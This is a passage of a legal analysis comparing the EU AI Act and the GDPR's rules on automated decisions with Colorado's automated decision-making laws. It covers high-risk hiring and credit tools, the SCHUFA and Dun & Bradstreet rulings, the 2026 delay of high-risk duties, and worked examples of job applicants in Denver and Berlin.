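| Health care | Eligibility for public health services, emergency triage | Medical devices can also qualify by the product route |
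| Essential government services | Granting, reducing, withdrawing or reclaiming public benefits | Little difference |

Annex III also covers biometrics, critical infrastructure, policing, migration and border control, the courts, and elections, none of which is among Colorado's seven domains. The listed police uses include lie detectors and tools for assessing the reliability of evidence or the risk of reoffending.

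Housing is the biggest gap in the EU AI Act's coverage of these decisions. A tool that helps a public authority decide who receives housing assistance is probably high-risk as a tool for public benefits. A private landlord's tool is high-risk only if it evaluates creditworthiness or produces a credit score. The Act's preamble mentions housing as one of the things that credit scores affect, so a tool that predicts late rent might qualify. A tool that predicts property damage, like the one that gave a Colorado tenant a score of 82, probably does not, even though it can harm the tenant just as much.

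The insurance gap is smaller in practice than it looks because Colorado's ADMT Act does not apply to the insurance business of insurers covered by the state's separate insurance provision.

### What a provider says the system is for

A system's intended purpose is the use its provider describes in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the provider of a general chatbot could not avoid the high-risk rules by excluding a use in its terms of service while promoting that use in its other marketing. If a provider presents a system as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as intended.

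The US Chamber of Commerce asked Colorado for nearly the opposite: a rule that a general prohibition in the terms of service is enough. The Commission's position deals better with companies that advertise a chatbot to recruiters but forbid its use for recruitment in their terms of service. However, the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

An employer can also become a provider. If it takes a chatbot that was not high-risk and sets it up to grade applicants, it changes the chatbot's intended purpose and takes on all the provider's duties under Article 25. The chatbot's maker must normally supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and give access for testing, unless it clearly specified that nobody may turn the system into a high-risk one. An employer that ignores that restriction would have to prove the safety of a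 model it cannot inspect, which should discourage most employers.

### The exemption for narrow tasks

A listed system escapes the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The system must also meet at least one of four conditions:

- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of something a person has already done;
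- it detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- it performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

Software that converts CVs into a common format would probably qualify, as would a tool that tidies the grammar of a manager's finished report.

The exemption resembles Colorado's test of material influence, but under the EU Act a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. Ranking applicants by how well they are likely to perform is profiling, so a CV ranker is high-risk even if the recruiter reads every application and gives the ranking little weight. Under Colorado's October draft, the same employer might have no duties to the applicants. The European rule is easier to apply because it depends on what the tool does, not on how each recruiter uses it. But it also imposes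 the full set of duties on tools that hardly affect anyone.

A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasoning before it sells the system, show the documents to the authorities on request, and register the system in an EU database. In July 2026 the EU simplified the entry, which no longer has to summarise why the provider considers the system exempt. Outsiders will still be able to see which of the four conditions the provider relied on, but they will have less information for disputing the exemption.

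### What the provider must do before selling

A company preparing to sell software that ranks job applicants, for example, will have to do the following under Articles 9 to 15 once the duties apply.

- **Manage risks.** The company must identify the foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including from foreseeable misuse, reduce them, and test the system against measures it set in advance. It must keep doing this for as long as the system is in use.
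- **Check the data.** The training and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The company must look for biases that could lead to discrimination and take steps to correct them.
- **Document the system** in enough detail for an authority to judge whether it complies, and keep the documents for ten years.
- **Build in logs** that automatically record events while the system runs.
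- **Write instructions** that tell the employer what the system can do, how accurate it is and where it is likely to fail.
- **Design for human oversight**, so that a person can understand the output, disregard it and stop the system.
- **Achieve appropriate accuracy**, robustness and cybersecurity.

The clearest contrast with Colorado is the EU duty to check the data for bias. Failing to check would itself break EU law, whereas a developer in Colorado need only disclose the limitations it knows about.

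Looking for bias often requires data on race, health or religion, which EU data protection law restricts heavily. Providers of high-risk systems could already use such data for bias checks when nothing else would work. The July 2026 amendments, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), extended this exception to deployers and the makers of other AI systems. Anyone using the exception must restrict access to the data and delete it once they have corrected the bias. The exception lets an employer test its hiring tool for racial disparities but does not require it to.

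The evidence for human oversight is weaker. The Act requires system designs that help the people overseeing them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much. The University of Washington hiring experiment suggests that awareness alone won't prevent much of this bias.

The company must then carry out a conformity assessment, a formal check that the system meets all these requirements. For hiring, credit, education and most other uses in Annex III, the company assesses its own system. Only some biometric systems need an assessment by an independent body. The company signs a declaration that the system conforms, puts the CE mark on it and registers it in the EU database. It also needs a quality management system, meaning written procedures for design, testing and correcting faults.

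Self-assessment keeps costs down, but it allows a hiring tool to reach the market without outside testing. An authority can still examine the documents later. After the sale, the provider must monitor how the system performs and report serious incidents, including breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights. Colorado's legislature dropped a similar duty in 2026.

### What the employer, bank or public body must do

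Article 26 contains most of the deployer's duties. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and monitor how the system works. If it controls the input data, it must ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative. If it has reason to think the system poses a risk, it must tell the provider and the authority and stop using the system.

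Unlike the EU AI Act, Colorado's law doesn't require deployers to follow the developer's instructions. But Colorado's deployers must keep compliance records for three years, while EU deployers need only keep the system's logs for six months unless another law requires longer. If an applicant in the EU begins a discrimination claim more than six months after a decision, the logs may no longer exist.

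An employer must inform workers' representatives and the affected workers before it uses a high-risk system at the workplace. Deployers of high-risk systems listed in Annex III that make or help make decisions about people must also inform those people that they are subject to the system. Under Colorado's statute, a general public notice is enough. Article 26 has no such provision, and it does not specify how much detail the deployer must give.

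The AI Act gives rejected applicants no right to have a person reconsider their case. Its oversight duties apply while the system is in use, whether or not anyone complains. It also gives people no general right to opt out of profiling. People who take part in real-world tests of unfinished systems must usually consent and may withdraw, but applicants cannot use the Act to make an employer switch off a system that is already on the market. Any right to human review or to opt out has to come from data protection law, chiefly Article 22 of the GDPR.

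### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Before first using a system, some deployers must also assess how their use of it could affect people's rights. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 27* applies this duty to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and anyone who deploys a listed system for credit scoring or for pricing and assessing risk in life and health insurance. Systems for critical infrastructure are exempt.

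A city council must therefore carry out an assessment for its hiring tool, but an ordinary private employer does not have to. A bank must carry one out for its credit model. Read literally, the rule also covers a landlord who runs a tool that evaluates applicants' creditworthiness, because the duty depends on the type of system and has no size threshold.

The assessment must describe how and how often the deployer will use the system, who is likely to be affected, what specific harm they could suffer, who will oversee the system, and what the deployer will do if things go wrong, including how people can complain. The deployer must send the results to the authority and update them when circumstances change. Since July 2026, the deployer has been able to refer to or copy from the data protection impact assessment that the GDPR may already require.

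The questionnaire that deployers will have to fill in for the fundamental rights impact assessment is still a draft. The European Commission opened a consultation on it on 16 November 2026, which runs until 15 January 2027, and is also looking for deployers to try the draft on their own systems (*Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*).

Colorado's nearest equivalent is the data protection assessment under its Privacy Act, which goes further on testing for disparate impact. But that act exempts most banks and insurers, the private companies that the European duty specifically covers.

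### The right to an explanation

Article 86 applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a system listed in Annex III, except for critical infrastructure systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

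The right applies even if the decision is not fully automated, so a bank cannot refuse to explain because an employee signed the letter. In other respects the right is weaker than Colorado's. The person has to ask for the explanation, and the Article sets no deadline and does not mention data sources, correction or review. It also applies only where EU law does not already provide such a right. The main elements of a decision ought to include the principal reasons, which Colorado's statute does not mention.

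A tenant who pays a double deposit because a tool predicted a risk of property damage probably has no right to an explanation under Article 86, since the tool is not listed in Annex III.

### Fines and authorities

Article 99 sets the maximum fine for banned practices at €35 million or 7% of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum is €15 million or 3% for breaches of most provider and deployer duties, and €7.5 million or 1% for giving authorities false information. Small and medium-sized companies face the lower of the two figures in each case. The July amendments extended this rule to slightly larger companies, known as small mid-caps, except for banned practices.

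The maximum EU fine depends heavily on the employer's size. An employer with a turnover of €2 billion that fails to inform applicants about its ranking tool faces a maximum of 3% of turnover, or €60 million. For a small employer with a turnover of €1 million, the maximum is €30,000. In Colorado, an employer of any size that leaves 77 people without a disclosure faces a maximum of about $1.54 million, which could ruin the small employer but would have little effect on the large one.

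The EU AI Act's penalty list includes Article 26 but not Article 27, on impact assessments, or Article 86, on the right to an explanation. The penalties for a bank that skips the assessment or refuses an explanation therefore depend on each country's rules.

National market surveillance authorities do most of the enforcement. For banks, the authority is normally the financial supervisor. The authorities can demand documents and data, order a company to correct a system, and remove it from the market. A company whose system poses a risk and breaches the Act gets at most fifteen working days to fix it, compared with sixty days to cure a violation in Colorado. The company may still be fined after fixing the system. Anyone can complain to an authority, but the Act itself gives people no right to compensation.

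The European Union also made the Commission's AI Office solely responsible for supervising most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. If the maker of a large chatbot sells a hiring product built on its own model, the AI Office will supervise that product, while national authorities supervise the unrelated employers who use it. The AI Office can fine the companies it supervises for breaching any part of the Act that applies to them.

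### The new timetable

The amending regulation is called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Negotiators reached a political agreement on it in May 2026. The Parliament approved the text on 16 June, and the Council, which represents the national governments, approved it on 29 June. The regulation took effect on 27 July, six days before most duties for high-risk AI systems would have begun.

| Date | What applies |
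|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans; measures to improve staff's understanding of AI |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose models; most provisions on governance and penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, including telling people that they are dealing with a chatbot |
| 2 December 2026 | The ninth ban, on systems that generate intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material |
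| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems. These contain the classification rules, the requirements for these systems, and the duties of providers and deployers, including the impact assessment. Article 86, which contains the right to an explanation, is in a different chapter, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026.

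In practice, hardly anyone can use the Article 86 right to an explanation yet. Under the amended Article 111, only the Act's bans apply to companies making or using high-risk systems that reach the market before the high-risk duties begin, unless someone significantly changes the system's design afterwards. Every hiring tool on the market today is such a system. Because the deployer owes the explanation, this exemption covers it even if, as an applicant could argue, Article 86 has its own starting date.

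### Standards and guidelines

The Act states its requirements in general terms, such as "appropriate" accuracy, and relies on technical standards to specify the details. If a provider follows a harmonised standard listed in the EU's Official Journal, the authorities must presume that the provider meets the requirements that the standard covers.

The standards are very late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission requested them in May 2023 from the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, which missed a deadline of April 2025 and then another in August. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first standard, which covers a provider's quality management, at the end of July 2026. The standard took legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert. The remaining standards for high-risk systems were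 still in development in October. A company can therefore show that it has good procedures, but it has no official benchmark for whether its data is representative or its tool is accurate enough.

The guidelines on classification are late as well. Article 6 required them by 2 February 2026, but the Commission published only a draft, in May. It planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026), but appears not to have done so by early December.

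### Whether the delay was justified

The amending regulation gives two main reasons for the delay. Standards and guidance were late, and so were many of the national authorities that are supposed to supervise the rules. Starting on time would have made compliance more expensive and led to different interpretations in different countries. Data Protection Report (2026) describes the extra time as a chance to finish the standards. Clancy (2026) reports in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* that banks were pleased.

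*EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) cites a Commission estimate that puts the cost for certain high-risk systems at €23,850 to €40,400 per system. The delay does not directly reduce that cost, but without it, a company that designed its own tests in 2026 might have had to pay for new ones when the standards arrived, which would be a serious waste for a small provider.

However, people will go another sixteen months without the protections. The EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights warns that AI can profoundly affect people's rights when it helps decide who receives public benefits or asylum (FRA, 2025). Those decisions continue while the standards bodies finish their work. The bodies had already missed two deadlines, and the new dates apply whether or not the standards are ready, so the EU could face the same choice again in late 2027.

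The reasons for delay are convincing for the provider's technical duties but much less convincing for some of the deployer's duties. An employer doesn't need a European standard to tell applicants that software ranks them, or to put a trained person in charge of that software. The employer does need to know whether its tool is high-risk, and the guidelines on that are unfinished, but a tool that ranks job applicants is about as clear a case of a high-risk system as the Act contains. The EU could have kept the original date for the duty to inform people and postponed the rest.

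The exemption for older systems makes the delay more harmful than a sixteen-month wait alone would be. If a company launches a hiring tool in November 2027, it can keep selling copies to private employers indefinitely without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. Most software changes often, so many tools will eventually lose the exemption. But the rule gives companies a reason to launch early and put off redesigns, including ones that would make a tool fairer.

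Colorado's duties depend on the date of the decision, regardless of the tool's age. If a private employer rejects someone in 2029 with the help of software that has not changed since 2026, the ADMT Act will give an applicant in Denver the right to a notice and an explanation, but the AI Act will give an applicant in Berlin neither.

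## What EU data protection law says about automated decisions

If exempt older software rejects an applicant in Berlin in 2029, the applicant may have no rights under the AI Act, but the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) will still apply. The GDPR has applied since May 2018 to organisations of any size that process personal data, whether or not their software counts as AI. It also covers decisions by employers, banks and insurers, most of which are outside Colorado's opt-out from profiling. The closest European counterparts to that opt-out are Article 22 of the GDPR, on automated decisions, and Article 21, on the right to object.

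### When a decision is solely automated

Article 22 gives people a "right not to be subject" to decisions that are based solely on automated processing, such as profiling, and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) treats this as three conditions: there must be a decision, it must be solely automated, and it must have one of those effects.

A decision has legal effects if it changes someone's rights, for example by cancelling a contract or refusing a benefit the law provides. The GDPR's preamble gives two examples of decisions with similarly significant effects: automatically refusing an online credit application and recruiting online without human intervention. Showing someone an advertisement for shoes would not normally have such an effect.

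The word "solely" excludes many more decisions from Article 22. Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018, a company cannot avoid the article by adding a token human reviewer. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. This standard is somewhat stricter than Colorado's test for refusing an opt-out. A leasing agent who thinks carefully about a tenant's score and looks at nothing else seems to count as human involvement in Colorado, but probably not under the European guidelines. The guidelines do not bind courts, however.

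### The three exceptions and their safeguards

An organisation may make a solely automated decision with significant effects only in one of three cases:

- the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person;
- EU or national law authorises the decision and lays down suitable safeguards;
- the person has explicitly consented.

Under the first and third exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about credit scores, the CJEU held that a law relying on the second exception must provide these safeguards too. Decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin, also need explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

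The GDPR describes human intervention in far less detail than Colorado's rules describe human review but, unlike Colorado's law, it does not limit the right to what is "commercially reasonable". The organisation normally has one month to respond to a request, which it can extend by two months for complex or numerous requests.

The contract exception covers only automated decisions that are "necessary" for the contract. Under the 2018 guidelines, a company must consider whether a less intrusive method would work. An employer with tens of thousands of applications for one job may need software for the first screening, but an employer with thirty applications would have difficulty arguing that it does.

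### Why a prohibition differs from an opt-out

The data protection authorities read the "right not to be subject" in Article 22 as a prohibition. The CJEU agreed in 2023, calling it a "prohibition in principle" that an organisation can breach even if nobody has invoked it. The wording could also have meant a right that people have to claim, like the rights to see or erase their data.

The exceptions support the reading that the law prohibits automated decisions by default. If these decisions were lawful until someone objected, a company would not need explicit consent from people who had not objected. Oddly, those people would also have no clear claim to the safeguards, which apply when an exception permits the decision.

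Suppose a property company's software decides 10,000 rental applications by itself. In Colorado, if the opt-out applies and 1% of the applicants use it, the company must stop profiling those 100 people but can continue with the other 9,900. In the EU, the company needs an exception that covers all 10,000 before it rejects anyone.

The prohibition's main advantage over an opt-out is that it protects people who never read the privacy notice. But if the company needs automation to conclude its leases, Article 22 lets it use the software on all 10,000 applicants, including the 100 who object. They can then ask for a person to intervene. Colorado's opt-out may offer those 100 people more, because they can refuse the profiling beforehand.

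### The right to object

Article 21 is more like an opt-out because the person has to object. It applies when an organisation justifies its processing by legitimate interests or a public task. The person must give reasons relating to their particular situation, such as a payment record that reflects a former partner's debts. The organisation must then stop, unless it shows compelling grounds that override the person's interests or needs the data for legal claims. Objections to direct marketing need no reasons, and the organisation must always comply.

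The right to object covers profiling whether or not a human takes part. A person who objects can also require the organisation to restrict its use of their data while it considers the objection. Colorado's opt-out rules do not expressly offer this restriction.

The right to object under Article 21 does not apply to processing that is necessary for a contract or based on consent, although people can withdraw consent. A landlord who scores an applicant as a necessary step towards a lease could therefore reject an objection. A credit agency has no contract with the people it scores, so it is more likely to rely on its legitimate interests and have to answer objections.

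### What organisations must disclose

Articles 13 and 14 require organisations to tell people about automated decisions under Article 22. Organisations must also give "meaningful information about the logic involved" and explain the significance and likely consequences of the processing. Article 13 covers data collected from the person, and the organisation must provide the information when it collects the data. Article 14 covers data obtained from elsewhere, usually with a deadline of one month. Article 15 lets the person request the same information later, along with a copy of their data.

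This is much more than Colorado's advance notice has to contain. But the GDPR requires an explanation of the logic only for decisions under Article 22. If a recruiter properly considers a ranking together with the rest of an application, the applicant may receive only the information the GDPR ordinarily requires, such as what data the employer collects and why. Colorado would still require its advance notice if the ranking materially influenced the decision.

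### SCHUFA: when a score is itself a decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, compares people with others who have similar characteristics and gives them a score that predicts whether they will repay. A lender refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to disclose her data and erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but refused to reveal the factors and their weights, citing trade secrecy. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

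The data protection authority in Hesse declined to order SCHUFA to do more. OQ challenged this before a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether producing the score was already an automated decision.

The CJEU held on 7 December 2023 that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The court read "decision" broadly enough to include a calculated probability, and SCHUFA had calculated the score automatically. The score also significantly affected OQ, the loan applicant, because the Wiesbaden court had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was too low.

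The judges were also concerned about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the logic behind its score, and the lender generally could not do so because it lacked the information. The lender could also avoid Article 22 by having an employee make the final decision, even if that employee almost always followed the score.

Boardman explains in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the judgment places duties on the credit agency as well as the lender. The agency now needs one of the three exceptions. The contract exception is awkward for an agency that has no contract with the borrower, but it refers to "a data controller", which might let the agency rely on the lender's contract. The Wiesbaden court thought that only one German provision could authorise the scoring, and doubted that the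 provision was valid, partly because it regulates how scores are used and not how they are produced. The CJEU left the provision's validity to the German court.

The ruling is hard to apply because whether a score counts as an automated decision depends on how someone else uses it. MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling* points out that the effect on the borrower depends mainly on how much weight lenders give the score. If one bank refuses nearly everyone who scores below 60 and another gives the same score little weight, the agency makes an automated decision when it scores for the first bank but perhaps not for the second. An agency that cannot see how its customers decide would be safer following the rules on automated decisions for all of them.

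It is also unclear how far the reasoning extends to a company that scores people with its own software. The broad meaning of "decision" would also cover a bank's internal score, but the concern about a gap in protection is weaker because the bank produces the score and can explain it. The Court limited its answer to scores that a credit agency sends to someone else, so a bank could argue that its employee's judgement keeps the process outside Article 22.

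### Dun & Bradstreet Austria: what explanation people can expect

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer known as CK a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her insufficiently creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet later gave her information that suggested very good credit standing and told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", but this did not explain the refusal.

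An Austrian court decided in October 2019 that the company had not explained the logic properly, or at least had not justified withholding it. The city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing that decision, refused to do so because it thought the company had done enough. CK went back to court, and the new court appointed an expert, who wanted the company to disclose CK's data, the formula, the value assigned to each factor and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also wanted the company to list scores produced by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check the answer.

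In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that people have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so that the person can understand which of their data the company used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The company cannot refuse on the grounds that the system is too complex to explain.

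The Court linked the explanation to the right to contest a decision, since people cannot argue effectively against reasons they do not understand. It suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. In the earlier example of a rental applicant who scored 53 against a pass mark of 65, the landlord could say that the applicant would have passed with a payment rating of 84 instead of 60. That would help the applicant more than "payment history", which Colorado's August draft might accept as a reason.

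People will find it harder to check whether such an explanation is true. This mattered in CK's case because the favourable information she received contradicted the actual result. The CJEU said that Dun & Bradstreet must explain the difference and that CK could use her right of access to obtain the actual credit profile. But the court did not adopt the expert's list as a general minimum, and an explanation simple enough for most people to understand will rarely let them reproduce the score.

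If a company believes that the explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give that material to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. The CJEU also rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a business secret, because the interests have to be weighed case by case. In Colorado, a deployer can withhold a trade secret on its own judgement if it tells the person it has done so. The European procedure is fairer to someone facing a doubtful claim of secrecy, but it is slow. CK was still trying to enforce her 2019 victory when the CJEU ruled in February 2025.

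### The proposal to change Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The proposal would have rewritten Article 22 to state when solely automated decisions are allowed, instead of starting from a right not to be subject to them. It would also have clarified that a decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it.

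The second change probably matters more in practice. A lender with enough staff to assess loan applications may struggle today to show that it needs to fully automate its decisions. Under the proposal, having those staff would not count against the lender. Borrowers would keep the right to human intervention but would more often have to ask for it after a refusal.

The Commission said the changes were clarifications that would increase legal certainty. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal moved Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. That objection is convincing for the contract exception, which covers the loans, leases and jobs for which people most need protection. It is less convincing as an objection to the new wording alone, because a rule that allows decisions only under listed conditions still prohibits all others.

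The national governments, which negotiate in the Council, seem to have accepted part of the objection. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed an early Council text that appeared to remove the change to Article 22's structure. The preamble to a May draft, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), again describes a right not to be subject to such decisions, but appears to keep the Commission's point about necessity. It adds that a company with several equally effective automated methods should use the least intrusive one. That would not help a borrower who wants a human decision, since it compares only automated methods.

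The EU's data protection authorities raised serious concerns about the wider proposal in February 2026, according to SCL's *EDPB and EDPS issue opinion on Digital Omnibus* (2026). One concern was the proposal's narrower definition of personal data. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the Council has also rejected this definition.

None of this is law yet. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, but Parliament had not agreed its own and faced more than 1,000 amendments (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and negotiations on a final text can begin only after that (Cornelißen, 2026, *Daten-Omnibus*). The current Article 22 therefore remains in force, and the Court's reading of it as a prohibition still applies.

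### How the thresholds compare

The table compares refusals of a loan, a lease or a job under the current Article 22 and Colorado's two laws. It leaves out exemptions, although loan and job decisions are usually exempt from the Colorado opt-out. The last column follows the October draft of Colorado's rules.

| How the organisation decides | GDPR Article 22 | Colorado opt-out | ADMT Act |
|---|---|---|---|
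| Software refuses alone | Applies | Company must honour it | Applies |
| An employee approves every output without considering it | Applies, under the 2018 guidelines | Company must honour it | Applies |
| An employee considers a credit agency's score and draws strongly on it | Applies to the agency's score, under SCHUFA | Company may refuse | Applies |
| An employee considers the company's own score and draws strongly on it | Unsettled | Company may refuse | Applies |
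| An employee gives the score the same weight as other evidence | Probably does not apply | Company may refuse | Applies |
| Other evidence plays a significantly larger role | Does not apply | Company may refuse | Probably does not apply |

The ADMT Act covers the most situations but requires less once it applies. A Colorado lender covered by the Act can keep using its tool if it follows the Act's procedures, while a European lender whose process falls under Article 22 may not use that process unless an exception applies. A higher threshold makes some sense for a prohibition, since banning every decision in which a score played some part would prohibit much of ordinary lending.

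The SCHUFA ruling narrows the gap between the two laws where an employee relies heavily on a score bought from another company. It does not help a borrower whose bank gives the score the same weight as payslips and references. In Colorado, that borrower would have a right to an explanation and a correction, and usually to a human review. In the EU, they could still see and correct their data under the GDPR, but they could get an explanation of the score's role only under Article 86 of the AI Act, once that right has practical effect.

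Borrowers may also find it harder to prove that the European threshold is met. Whether a bank "draws strongly" on a score depends on how it treats many applicants, but a rejected borrower sees only one decision. Colorado's draft eases this problem by presuming material influence unless the deployer rebuts it. The GDPR requires organisations to be able to demonstrate that they comply, but it has no such presumption about a score's weight.

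## Two cases worked through under Colorado and EU law

An employer with offices in Denver and Berlin advertises a sales job in each city. Both offices use the same ranking software, which the company bought in June 2026. Applications open on 1 February 2027, and 87 people apply in each city. On 26 February the software ranks each city's applicants by predicted job performance. In each city, the recruiter invites the top ten to interviews and rejects the other 77 on 1 March without opening their files.

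The numbers come from an example in the August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*. In that example, the tool also uses a background report. This employer's tool uses only what applicants submit, so no federal notice could replace Colorado's.

### The job applicant in Denver

The vendor did not have to test the software or get anyone's approval before selling it in Colorado. From 1 January 2027 it must give the employer the documentation required of developers, even for a sale in 2026, because the law requires developers to supply it to every deployer, with no exception for earlier customers. The employer needs the documents before 26 February because it may soon have to explain 77 refusals.

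The employer would struggle to prove that the recruiter chose the ten herself, even if she feels that she did. The attorney general's adopted rules, as Staney quotes them, presume that a rank influenced the decision if the deployer reviewed it "before or during the decision-making process". To rebut this, the employer would need evidence of what else the recruiter looked at, how much time she had and whether she had the authority to disagree, but for the 77 she looked at nothing but the rank.

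The employer must therefore give every applicant advance notice, which it can post beside the button that starts the application. The statute allows notice any time before the employer uses the tool, but a notice posted on 25 February would miss everyone who applied earlier and never returned to the page.

An applicant who reads the notice and objects to being ranked can avoid it only by not applying, because the Colorado Privacy Act's profiling opt-out excludes job applicants. Applicants in California may be no better off. According to Zweifel-Keegan, businesses there must normally offer either an opt-out or a human appeal. They need not offer either if they use the technology solely to assess someone's ability to do the job and it works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination.

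After the refusal, the dates run as follows for an applicant whom the software ranked 41st:

- **1 March 2027:** the employer makes the decision, which starts the thirty days.
- **31 March:** the last day to send her the disclosure. Under the August draft, sending it counts as notification, so a letter posted that day is on time even if it arrives in April.
- **2 April:** she asks for her data and for a human review.
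- **12 April:** the employer must have confirmed the request for review.
- **17 May:** the employer must have answered both requests.
- **1 March 2030:** the employer must keep its records of the decision until at least this date.

She could wait to see her data before deciding what to contest. But if the data arrives on 17 May and she asks for a review that day, the answer may not come until 1 July, four months after the refusal. Asking for the data and the review together is faster, but she then has to contest the ranking using only the disclosure. Either way, someone else may well have the job by the time she gets an answer.

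The August draft lets her learn the tool's name, version and developer without proving who she is, but the employer must check her identity before releasing her own data. The employer may not retaliate against her for asking, which matters if she applies there again.

Someone other than the recruiter should conduct her review and read her application. The reply must state the type of review, the factors the reviewer considered and why the refusal was upheld or overturned. If all 77 applicants asked for a review and each took twenty minutes, the work would take about 26 hours. Crenshaw complained that the Department of Law had published no quantitative analysis of what its rules would cost businesses. For this employer, the cost of the reviews looks modest, although setting up the process would cost extra.

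The employer may owe more than 77 disclosures. Suppose it hires one of the ten interviewees on 22 March, after giving the software's score the same weight as the interviewers' marks. The tool has then also influenced an adverse outcome for the other nine, and their disclosures are due by 21 April. If the interviewers never saw the scores, the employer could argue that the tool played no part in this second decision.

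Only the attorney general can penalise the employer for failing to send the disclosures, and a warning on 1 June would normally give the employer until 31 July to cure the violation. If the court in Denver has not ruled on xAI's challenge by mid-March, its order may protect the employer from any penalty for missing the deadline. The applicant can still bring a discrimination claim under existing law.

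### The job applicant in Berlin

Under the EU AI Act, software that ranks applicants by expected performance is high-risk, but the duties for high-risk systems do not apply on 1 March 2027. They start on 2 December 2027 and will not cover this tool unless someone significantly changes its design, because it was on the market before that date. In the meantime, only the Act's bans restrict how the employer uses it. This would still be the case for a refusal on 1 March 2028 if the software had not changed.

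If the vendor instead first sold the tool in January 2028, it would have to meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems before the sale. The employer would have to tell applicants about the tool and, if it rejected one that March, keep its logs of the decision until about 1 September 2028. The rejected applicant could ask for an explanation, but not for a human review.

The GDPR already applies in March 2027, and it may forbid automated refusals that Colorado law allows the Denver office to make if it gives notice and sends 77 letters. Nobody considered the 77 applications, so the refusals are probably solely automated decisions under Article 22. The recruiter chose only how many people to invite, and the software determined who they were, though the employer might argue that she made the decisions by reading the ranked list.

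The employer therefore needs one of the three exceptions. It could claim that automation was necessary for entering into a contract, but the claim is weak because one person could read all 87 applications in about two working days, at ten minutes each. Consent is also doubtful because it must be freely given, and an applicant who fears losing the interview cannot easily refuse. No German law obviously authorises a private employer to reject applicants this way. The decision may therefore be unlawful even if nobody objects, which makes an opt-out less important than in Denver.

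The employer also has duties before it starts the automated evaluation. It probably needs a data protection impact assessment, because it is using the evaluation to make decisions that significantly affect people. When it collects applications, it must tell applicants about the automated decision and its logic. The GDPR places both duties on the employer and doesn't make them conditions the vendor must meet to sell the system.

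After the refusal, the Berlin applicant has to ask for an explanation, because the GDPR does not require the employer to send her one by 31 March. If she asks on 2 April, she should normally receive her data and a meaningful explanation by early May, or by early July if the employer can justify an extension. If an exception applies, she can have a person reconsider the decision. If none applies, she can complain that the employer had no right to make the decision this way.

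The Denver office must keep records for at least three years, while the Berlin office must delete personal data once it no longer needs it. The Berlin office must still be able to prove that it complied with the GDPR. A company that applied one retention period to both offices could easily break one of the laws.

Berlin's data protection authority can fine the employer up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaching Article 22. The employer has no guaranteed period to cure the violation first. The applicant can also sue for compensation if the breach harmed her, whether or not the authority acts.

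The Berlin applicant's advantage over the Denver applicant depends on how little the recruiter did. If the recruiter had read all 87 applications and given the ranking the same weight as her own opinion, the Berlin applicant would probably lose her Article 22 rights, while the Denver applicant would keep her disclosure and review.

### The borrower in Denver

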